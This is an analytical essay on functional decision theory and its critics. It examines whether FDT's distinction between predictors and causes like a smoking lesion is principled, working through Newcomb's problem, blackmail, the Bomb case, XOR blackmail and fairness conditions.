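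According to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), the agent refuses to cross the bridge no matter what probabilities she started with, and one proposed remedy is to let her suppositions about an act differ from what she can prove about it. Her suppositions would then be partly her own invention. *Embedded Agency* objects that calling them subjective doesn't remove the mystery, because intelligent agents do something we don't yet understand when they make real decisions.

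### Whether CDT has the same problem

MacAskill calls FDT a "promissory note" because Yudkowsky and Soares give no account of its suppositions. Demski replies, crediting the point to Yudkowsky, that a CDT agent also starts with a graph somebody has given her. He agrees that the difficulty is serious and says it would seem damning if some other approach avoided it, but he thinks none does.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that ordinary suppositions about acts also suppose something impossible. If the world is deterministic, nothing could have happened differently, so asking what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise is already confused. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a good decision process should itself be deterministic, even when it recommends tossing a coin. On this view, supposing a different act and supposing a different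 output from the decision process are the same kind of reasoning.

Demski first argued for a similar conclusion because physics is mathematics, so suppositions about physical events are ultimately mathematical. He added that a CDT agent should be able to make decisions even if the universe is a mathematical object, as the physicist Max Tegmark has proposed. A commenter replied that a mathematical description of a physical system can still have well-defined causal suppositions, since one can replace the system's state at some moment with another and apply the laws from there. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

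The commenter's answer also applies to the argument from determinism. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws together rule out any other act, but the past could have been different without contradiction. A fixed function couldn't have returned anything else on the same input, whatever the past had been. Schwarz makes a related point against Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim that a CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function's behaviour stays the same. He says that someone who imagines taking one box also imagines her decision function returning "one-box". That scenario is possible if "her decision function" means whichever function she happens to have.

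So CDT doesn't share FDT's problem with impossible suppositions. Demski points out that an EDT agent who can prove that she won't take both boxes can't condition on taking them, and he thinks any evidential theory for agents that are computer programs has to deal with this. A CDT agent can set the value of her act even if she is certain that she won't perform it. The comparison between CDT and FDT comes down to how each agent would learn her graph.

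### Learning which arrows to draw

Pearl's methods can often recover causal arrows from data alone. Suppose that rain and a sprinkler each make a pavement wet, and that neither affects the other. They are uncorrelated overall, but they become correlated on days when the pavement is wet, because a wet day without rain was probably a day when the sprinkler was on. Suppose instead that the season controls both the rain and the sprinkler. They are then correlated overall but uncorrelated within each season. Because these two causal graphs predict different patterns, observations can rule one out. If two graphs predict the same patterns, a researcher can intervene, for example by pouring water on the pavement to see whether it rains.

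These methods don't tell an agent which variable to imagine changing when she makes a decision. The forum post *Decision theory* lists three candidates, which are her act, her "innards" and the output of her algorithm. An agent who imagines different innards one-boxes, because those innards would have caused the predictor, who scanned her brain, to fill the box. This is close to the causal line that came out of the precommitment argument. For two of the candidates there is a corresponding experiment:

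| What changes | Newcomb's forecast | The lesion | The alien's choice | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same | Let a coin decide what she does |
| Her innards, before the forecast | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Persuade her to choose differently |
| Her function's output | Changes | Stays the same | Changes | None, since a function's output can't vary |

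The last row gives FDT's entries, which differ from those in the row above only for the alien. Experiments can support FDT's treatment of the predictor and the lesion, but they therefore support the causal line equally well.

Yudkowsky's example of calculators on Neptune and in Mongolia suggests a way to detect a shared function without an experiment. Suppose someone has inspected both machines but hasn't worked out the product they are both computing. She knows it is either 669186 or 669168 and thinks these equally likely. She is almost certain that the two displays will match. But an ordinary causal graph would imply a probability of only 50%, because once she knows the full state of two separate machines, learning what one displays shouldn't change her beliefs about the other. Her graph therefore needs another variable, for the product itself.

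This test gives the right result in the two main problems. If a person knows the state of her artery, her decision to smoke gives her no further evidence about cancer. If she has inspected both her own brain and the predictor's model of it, without working out what either will do, the model's answer is still strong evidence about her own. The test also picks out the alien. But it works only for someone who knows all the relevant physical facts and hasn't yet done the calculation. Real agents usually know little about the predictor's brain and may find their own choice easy to work out.

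Demski thinks FDT's graph may sometimes be easier to learn than the causal one. He imagines a robot that repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot changes its move, its opponent's move changes too. Demski suggests that the robot would more easily infer that it controls its opponent than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. Existing tests for causation don't account for uncertainty about logic, so he expects them to treat it as physical uncertainty and produce something like FDT's arrows. He admits that this would be an accident, with no principle behind it.

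The example is a good reason not to assume that causal structure is always the easier kind to discover. A robot that smoked on some days and not on others would also find that its lesion never changed, so it could learn to treat its copy and its lesion differently. But what it learns depends on how it varies its moves. If it follows a rule that its copy also follows, their moves match, and it draws an arrow. If each uses its own source of physical randomness, their moves stop matching, and the arrow disappears. The matching moves also come from different rounds, in which the robot has different memories and so gives its function different inputs. They show that the two programs agree on many inputs. The robot still has to infer what its copy would have done in this round if its own function had returned something else, and someone who meets Newcomb's predictor only once has no earlier rounds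 to learn from.

An agent who has found a shared function must still decide which mathematical facts depend on which. An FDT agent's function returns "one-box" in Newcomb's problem because $990,000 is more than $11,000. To suppose that it returned "two-box", she could imagine the comparison coming out the other way, in which case an accountant comparing the same numbers would also get the wrong answer. Or she could hold the comparison fixed and imagine the function ignoring it. She should presumably hold it fixed, just as she holds the lesion fixed, because the comparison helps to determine the output and not the reverse. But if the function returns "one-box" exactly when the first sum is larger, one can prove the output from the comparison or the comparison from the output.

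The forum post *my intuitions on counterlogical reasoning* proposes three conditions for a relation that would supply the missing direction: no claim derives itself; if A derives B, then B doesn't derive A; and if A derives B and B derives C, then A derives C. These conditions rule out loops, but far too many relations satisfy them, including one in which each mathematical claim derives every claim that comes after it alphabetically. A functional decision theorist might instead take the direction from the steps of the agent's own reasoning, in which the comparison comes before the choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares count two calculators of different design as computing the same function, and a function in that sense has no steps to order.

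## Whether the line was drawn to fit the verdicts

Nobody can yet derive the arrows in an FDT agent's graph from a description of her world, so whoever analyses a problem has to draw them by hand. Yudkowsky and Soares first say that the agent who does best one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, and only then ask what difference between the predictor and the lesion could justify her choices. A critic might suspect that they drew the arrow in the predictor graph and left it out of the lesion graph to get those verdicts.

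### The charge and who makes it

The charge that the line was drawn to fit the verdicts could be a claim about what Yudkowsky and Soares were thinking. None of the critics discussed here offers evidence for that, and such evidence wouldn't settle much, because people often find sound principles by looking for ones that give answers they already believe. The charge is more serious as a claim that, in the theory itself, only the wanted verdict determines where an arrow goes in FDT's graph. One-boxing and smoking would then give FDT no support, since the same rule would have fitted any other pair of verdicts.

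The worry that the line was drawn to fit the verdicts grows with the number of problems. For the hidden fact in each problem, a theorist either draws an arrow from the agent's function or leaves it out. Two problems allow four combinations of verdicts, and six allow 2⁶ = 64. A theorist who could place the arrows freely could produce all 64 from the same rule, so no case could show that she was wrong.

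MacAskill comes closest to charging that the line was drawn to fit the verdicts, though he doesn't accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing this. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he says it "seems arbitrary" that a cause should matter more because it works through another agent. He also says the best reply to his puzzle about calculators would be a compelling account of computation that gives Yudkowsky and Soares "the answers they want", which they still have to supply. Schwarz makes a related complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*, where he says that standard decision theories rest on general arguments as well as intuitions about cases, and that he would like to see such an argument for FDT.

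Yudkowsky and Soares raise a version of the worry themselves. They imagine a critic who says that FDT agents are deluded about what they control, and that the "hand-picked dilemmas" in the paper happen to reward the delusion. They reply that a CDT agent in a deterministic world also imagines acts she can't perform, which addresses the charge of delusion but not how they picked the dilemmas.

They also say that FDT needs no "ad-hoc adjustments for each new decision problem". The rule does stay the same, but the graph changes from problem to problem, and the verdict changes with it. A CDT agent also needs a new graph for each problem, although experiments can often show whether a causal arrow belongs in the graph.

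### Revising a theory and fitting it

Philosophers normally test theories against judgements about cases. John Rawls called the aim of this process reflective equilibrium. A theorist revises a principle when it conflicts with a judgement she is sure of, and gives up a judgement when the principle has better support. Causal decision theorists do the same when they use the verdict on smoking as evidence against EDT.

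Demski openly treats the cases where FDT seems to two-box too often as extra requirements on a future account of dependence. This is sensible for an unfinished theory, because researchers can use the requirements to guide their search for that account. But a case can't refute the theory until someone has written the account.

One can still tell revising the line from fitting it to the verdicts by checking whether a change made for one case affects others. Suppose a functional decision theorist wants to one-box against the nationality predictor, and decides that a correlation with her choice is enough to make the forecast depend on her function. If she applies this rule everywhere, she also has to give up smoking in the lesion case. If she applies it only to forecasts, she can one-box and smoke, but she needs a reason for the exception other than the verdicts themselves. Demski's suggestion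 that some of the people in the statistics share her function is such a reason, because it would apply to any statistics about choices and to none about arteries.

The nationality predictor is also a useful test because MacAskill proposed it after Yudkowsky and Soares had published their theory. He presented two-boxing against it as an embarrassing result for FDT. Several commenters replied that two-boxing was correct, and one said he would worry about FDT if it recommended one-boxing. They accepted the verdict their line gave, although MacAskill had expected them to avoid it.

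### Verdicts that few people want

FDT's defenders accept much less popular verdicts than this one. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy will take her to the city only if convinced that she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Once she is there, nothing forces her to pay. Many people think she should pay anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. In each case, someone has given the agent a benefit worth $1,000,000 because they expected her to give up $1,000 afterwards. Yet the most common view is that an agent who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend giving up the $1,000 in both problems, and say it is hard to trust intuitions that depend so much on how a case is framed.

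Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a blackmailer who has written a program that will publish a secret unless the agent pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if she predicts that the agent would pay. An FDT agent refuses, even after the program has started, as long as the blackmailer mistakes refusers for payers less than 0.1% of the time. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent would pay at an error rate of 0.011%. Refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.) Schwarz considers an agent who could escape ruin by paying $1, and calls the advice to refuse "insane". He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

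FDT's verdict in MacAskill's Bomb case is harder still to accept. The agent sees a bomb in Left, and taking Right costs her $100. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most. She should pay the $100, as CDT and EDT both recommend, but FDT recommends taking Left.

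Demski defends this by calculating expected utility from the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent sees where the bomb is. Let L be the dollar equivalent of how bad it would be to burn to death. The predictor errs about one agent in a trillion trillion, or 10²⁴. The expected losses are:

- if she would take Left on seeing the bomb: L ÷ 10²⁴
- if she would take Right on seeing the bomb: about $100

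Being disposed to take Left is better unless L, the dollar equivalent of the death, is more than $10²⁶. If the death is as bad as losing $10 million, the expected loss is $10⁻¹⁷. Out of a trillion trillion people with this disposition, about one burns and each of the others saves $100. Demski compares someone who objects to Left to a gambler who loses a bet at excellent odds and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed.

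These comparisons show that a good policy can end badly, and MacAskill can accept that. But the gambler and the passengers can do nothing once they get the bad news, while the agent in Bomb can still take Right and live. The dispute is over whether she should still follow a calculation that was right before she looked.

MacAskill objects that prior expected utility is a poor standard even for ordinary choices. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. By her earlier probabilities, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that the earlier probabilities should be used to rank policies rather than individual choices, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" is a better policy than "eat avocado whatever I learn". So the standard lets an agent use new information. It departs from ordinary reasoning in cases like Bomb,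 where a forecast of the agent's policy affects what she sees.

Even Demski's defence requires the simulated agent and the real agent to have the same inputs. A commenter pointed out that MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb in Left, the predictor forecast a choice based on a different observation. A real agent who would take an empty Left, and now sees a bomb there, can infer that the predictor made a mistake. Under updateless decision theory she should then take Right, and she has to take Left and burn only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

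Bomb is evidence that nobody fitted FDT as a whole to popular verdicts, but it is weaker evidence that nobody fitted the line between lesions and predictors to them. The FDT agent takes Left partly because she thinks the forecast depends on her function, and partly because she doesn't hold fixed the bomb in front of her. A theorist could keep the first idea and have her hold the bomb fixed. She would still treat lesions and predictors differently, but she would take Right, because the bomb would be there in every hypothetical she considered. Yudkowsky's earlier theory was of roughly this kind. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Soares worked, says that his theory "made the mistake of conditioning on observations". The line is therefore older than the feature that makes FDT's advice in Bomb so shocking.

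Some of FDT's other unpopular results come from its line between lesions and predictors. If the agent shares a function with an alien, she cooperates with it even though she could never have influenced it. If the functional decision theorist groups inputs loosely, the man in Schwarz's Procreation case chooses to have children who will make him miserable. A theorist who only wanted popular verdicts would have had no reason to accept either result.

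### Commitment without the line

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), separates the same two parts of the theory. He suggests that people stop presenting FDT's stranger verdicts as claims about which act is rational. He proposes instead that an agent make what he calls the great commitment, resolving now to do whatever it would have been good to have bound herself to do. When she later refuses a blackmailer or pays a driver, she is being loyal to her past self.

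Schmied applies this to a version of Bomb in which Right contains a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. He specifies that the prediction was about what the agent would do on seeing a live bomb in Left, so the inputs match. His agent panics, works out what she would have committed to, reaches for Right, and finally takes Left. Schmied thinks the advice is the same as FDT's but easier to understand. However, he says that this isn't his preferred view and that it ultimately fails because no one can avoid metaphysics.

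MacAskill had suggested another way of separating the two questions. On his "global" version of CDT, an agent assesses acts, characters and rules alike by their expected effects, so defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if one should be the sort of person who cooperates. The agent still chooses the final act by CDT, whereas Schmied's commitment is supposed to govern that choice.

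Schmied says the great commitment is good by definition, since it covers only what it would be good to cover. For the same reason, an agent can't use it to choose until someone says what would have happened if the agent had committed to something else. He acknowledges in a note that the agent still needs correct counterfactuals, but regards this as a separate issue that already divides CDT from EDT. His proposal makes Bomb less strange, but it doesn't help decide whether a cancer or a forecast should vary with the agent's decision.

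### A forecast and an infestation in one problem

XOR blackmail, the earlier case of the letter about termites, tests the line better than Bomb because it contains both a fact that the agent can't influence and a forecast.

Let p be the probability that the house has termites, before any letter arrives. An FDT agent keeps p fixed and lets the letter vary, so that payers get it only when the house is sound and refusers only when it isn't. Her expected losses are:

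- paying: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000
- refusing: p × $1,000,000

Refusing saves $1,000 times the chance that there are no termites, which is $900 if the chance of termites is 10%. An EDT agent who has received the letter instead lets the termites vary with her choice, so she prefers paying by $999,000. A CDT agent holds both the letter and the termites fixed, and refuses in order to save the full $1,000. The arrow to the letter therefore changes the size of the saving but not the verdict, which depends on leaving out an arrow to the termites.

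One can justify leaving it out without mentioning decision theory. Imagine 1,000 households, of which 100 have termites, and suppose that half of each group would pay:

| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | 50 households, no letter | 50 households, letter |
| No termites | 450 households, letter | 450 households, no letter |

Among the 500 households that get the letter, no payer has termites and every refuser does. Among all 1,000 households, termites are equally common in payers and refusers. The correlation appears only because the predictor selects whom to write to, as in the example of the rain and the sprinkler. An investigator could discover this from the records without a view on whether people should pay.

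So the separation of the letter from the termites was not arbitrary. The line also predates this problem, which Soares and Fallenstein published in 2015, five years after Yudkowsky had distinguished the predictor from the lesion. But the records show that a person's disposition to pay doesn't affect whether she has termites. This is a causal fact, so it supports the causal line as much as FDT's. The termites are also easier to classify than the lesion, because they don't make anyone pay and their correlation with paying disappears in the whole population, while the lesion makes people smoke and remains correlated with smoking in the whole population.

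An EDT agent can refuse too, if she decides before the letter arrives. Deciding to pay is then no evidence about termites, so she calculates the same $900 advantage for refusing. A commenter on Schmied's post observes that a precommitment has to come before the letter, but not necessarily before the infestation. An evidential theorist who had made the great commitment would therefore refuse without needing to distinguish predictor-like from lesion-like things. Schmied thinks an evidential version of his theory works. It would also allow smoking, unless a commitment to smoke is itself a sign of the lesion, in which case the evidential theorist still has to abstain.

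### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by claiming that its agents end up with more utility. They admit that no theory does best in every conceivable problem. A predictor could reward only followers of "alphabetical decision theory", which always picks the act that comes first in the alphabet, or a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to people who follow EDT. So they claim superiority only for "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

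This restriction resembles the line between lesions and predictors. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds to what the agent's function returns, while the mind reader's problem is unfair because she responds to which theory the agent follows. Her reward depends on which function the agent runs, which is also what the lesion determines in the smoking lesion problem. By excluding rewards for decision procedures, Yudkowsky and Soares leave mainly problems in which a procedure's output matters, and it would be unsurprising if an agent who attends to that output did well in them.

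Fairness can't be exactly the same distinction, though. Read literally, the fairness condition makes the smoking lesion problem unfair, because the agent's risk of cancer depends on the lesion and not on what she does. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares cite EDT's poor performance on that problem as evidence against EDT. They could say that a fair problem may contain background facts, such as a lesion or a coin toss, provided that these are the same whichever theory the agent follows. That repair is sensible, and one can check it by comparing groups of people who follow different theories. But the comparison supports both the causal line and FDT's.

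Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case in a footnote. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while CDT and EDT agents might win. The outcome depends on what each agent does, so the problem seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, but Yudkowsky and Soares regard it as intuitively unfair to the FDT agent. They say one should compare her result with a CDT agent's result against a copy of a CDT agent, but that they don't know how to find such a counterpart for every problem. To explain why the original game is unfair, they have to say that the copy's act depends on the FDT agent's function and not on her rivals' functions. A functional decision theorist needs this account of dependence to tell which problems are fair, so she can't use fairness to support it.

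MacAskill calls it a weak argument for FDT that it does best in a class of problems nobody can define. He adds that the comparison begs the question even in the standard cases, since a causal decision theorist believes two-boxing has the higher expected utility. Schwarz notes that an agent who sees $1,000,000 in a transparent box gets more by taking both boxes, and that FDT agents look better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent sees a full box. He thinks it is reasonable to count this when it results from the agent's own dispositions, but says FDT would still do badly in a world that gave its followers worse options.

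Demski agrees that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined fairness, but his one-player games don't need a definition. Their payoffs depend only on the moves, not on the theory that chose them, so no unfair problem can arise. Updateless decision theory picks the strategy with the highest expected utility at the start of the game. This standard is clear, but the modeller still has to stipulate which predictors contain the player.

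He also thinks FDT has an advantage over its rivals that doesn't rely on fairness. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for later problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theories, while an FDT agent would keep hers. This comparison judges each theory by its own standards. But a CDT agent would want a procedure that one-boxes only against predictors her choice of procedure can still influence. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say she would keep using CDT in any Newcomblike problem already under way. She wouldn't choose to cooperate with the alien either, so where the causal line and FDT's differ, her choice supports the causal one.

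### Four criteria and six cases

Whether the line fits only the cases Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind depends on what it implies for other cases. They describe a predictor as computing the same function as the agent, having an accurate representation of that function, or corresponding reliably to the agent's decision. The precommitment argument suggests a causal criterion, on which a hidden fact belongs with predictors if changing the agent's disposition at some time would change that fact.

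The table applies each criterion to six hidden facts. "Yes" means that the agent should treat the fact as varying with her decision. The gene reader works out the agent's whole decision procedure from her genome, and the independent twin is the alien who shares the agent's function. The person who reads S is MacAskill's onlooker, who fills the box if she sees that a physical process, S, will make the agent one-box. The nationality predictor is right 60% of the time, and the other facts match the agent's choice 99% of the time. The last column gives the verdicts that follow from what FDT's proponents have said about each case.

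| Hidden fact | Same function | Accurate representation | Reliable correspondence | Causal position | Proponents' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by simulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One-box |
| Independent twin's choice | Yes | No | Yes | No | Cooperate |
| Forecast by nationality | No answer | No | No answer | No | Two-box, with some doubts |
| Forecast by the gene reader | No answer | Yes | Yes | No | None given |
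| Forecast by the person who reads S | No answer | No answer | Yes | No | Two-box |
| Cancer caused by the lesion | No | No | Yes | No | Smoke |

The same-function criterion doesn't settle the nationality case because some of the people behind the statistics may share the agent's function, and nobody has said how similar they must be to do so. It doesn't settle the gene reader case either, because he might deduce what the agent's procedure returns without running it, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether that counts as computing the function. MacAskill doesn't explain how the onlooker gets from S to her conclusion, so it's unclear whether she runs or represents anything. Nobody has said whether 60% is reliable enough to count as reliable correspondence.

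Drawing the line by accurate representation or by causal position puts the twin on the wrong side, and drawing it by reliable correspondence puts the lesion on the wrong side. A test of whether two systems compute the same function gives the intended verdict in every case it decides, but it leaves half of the cases open.

A functional decision theorist could put on the predictor side of the line anything that either computes the agent's function or accurately represents it. This would add the gene reader to the simulator and the twin, and still exclude the lesion. A critic who suspects the line was drawn to fit the verdicts would object to the "or", since each half covers a case that the other misses. The functional decision theorist can reply that both halves express the same idea, that the hidden fact would have been different if the agent's function had returned something else.

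This reply makes the line look much less ad hoc, but people who accept it can still disagree about a case. MacAskill and the commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* both applied Yudkowsky and Soares's published theory to the person who reads S, and they reached opposite verdicts.
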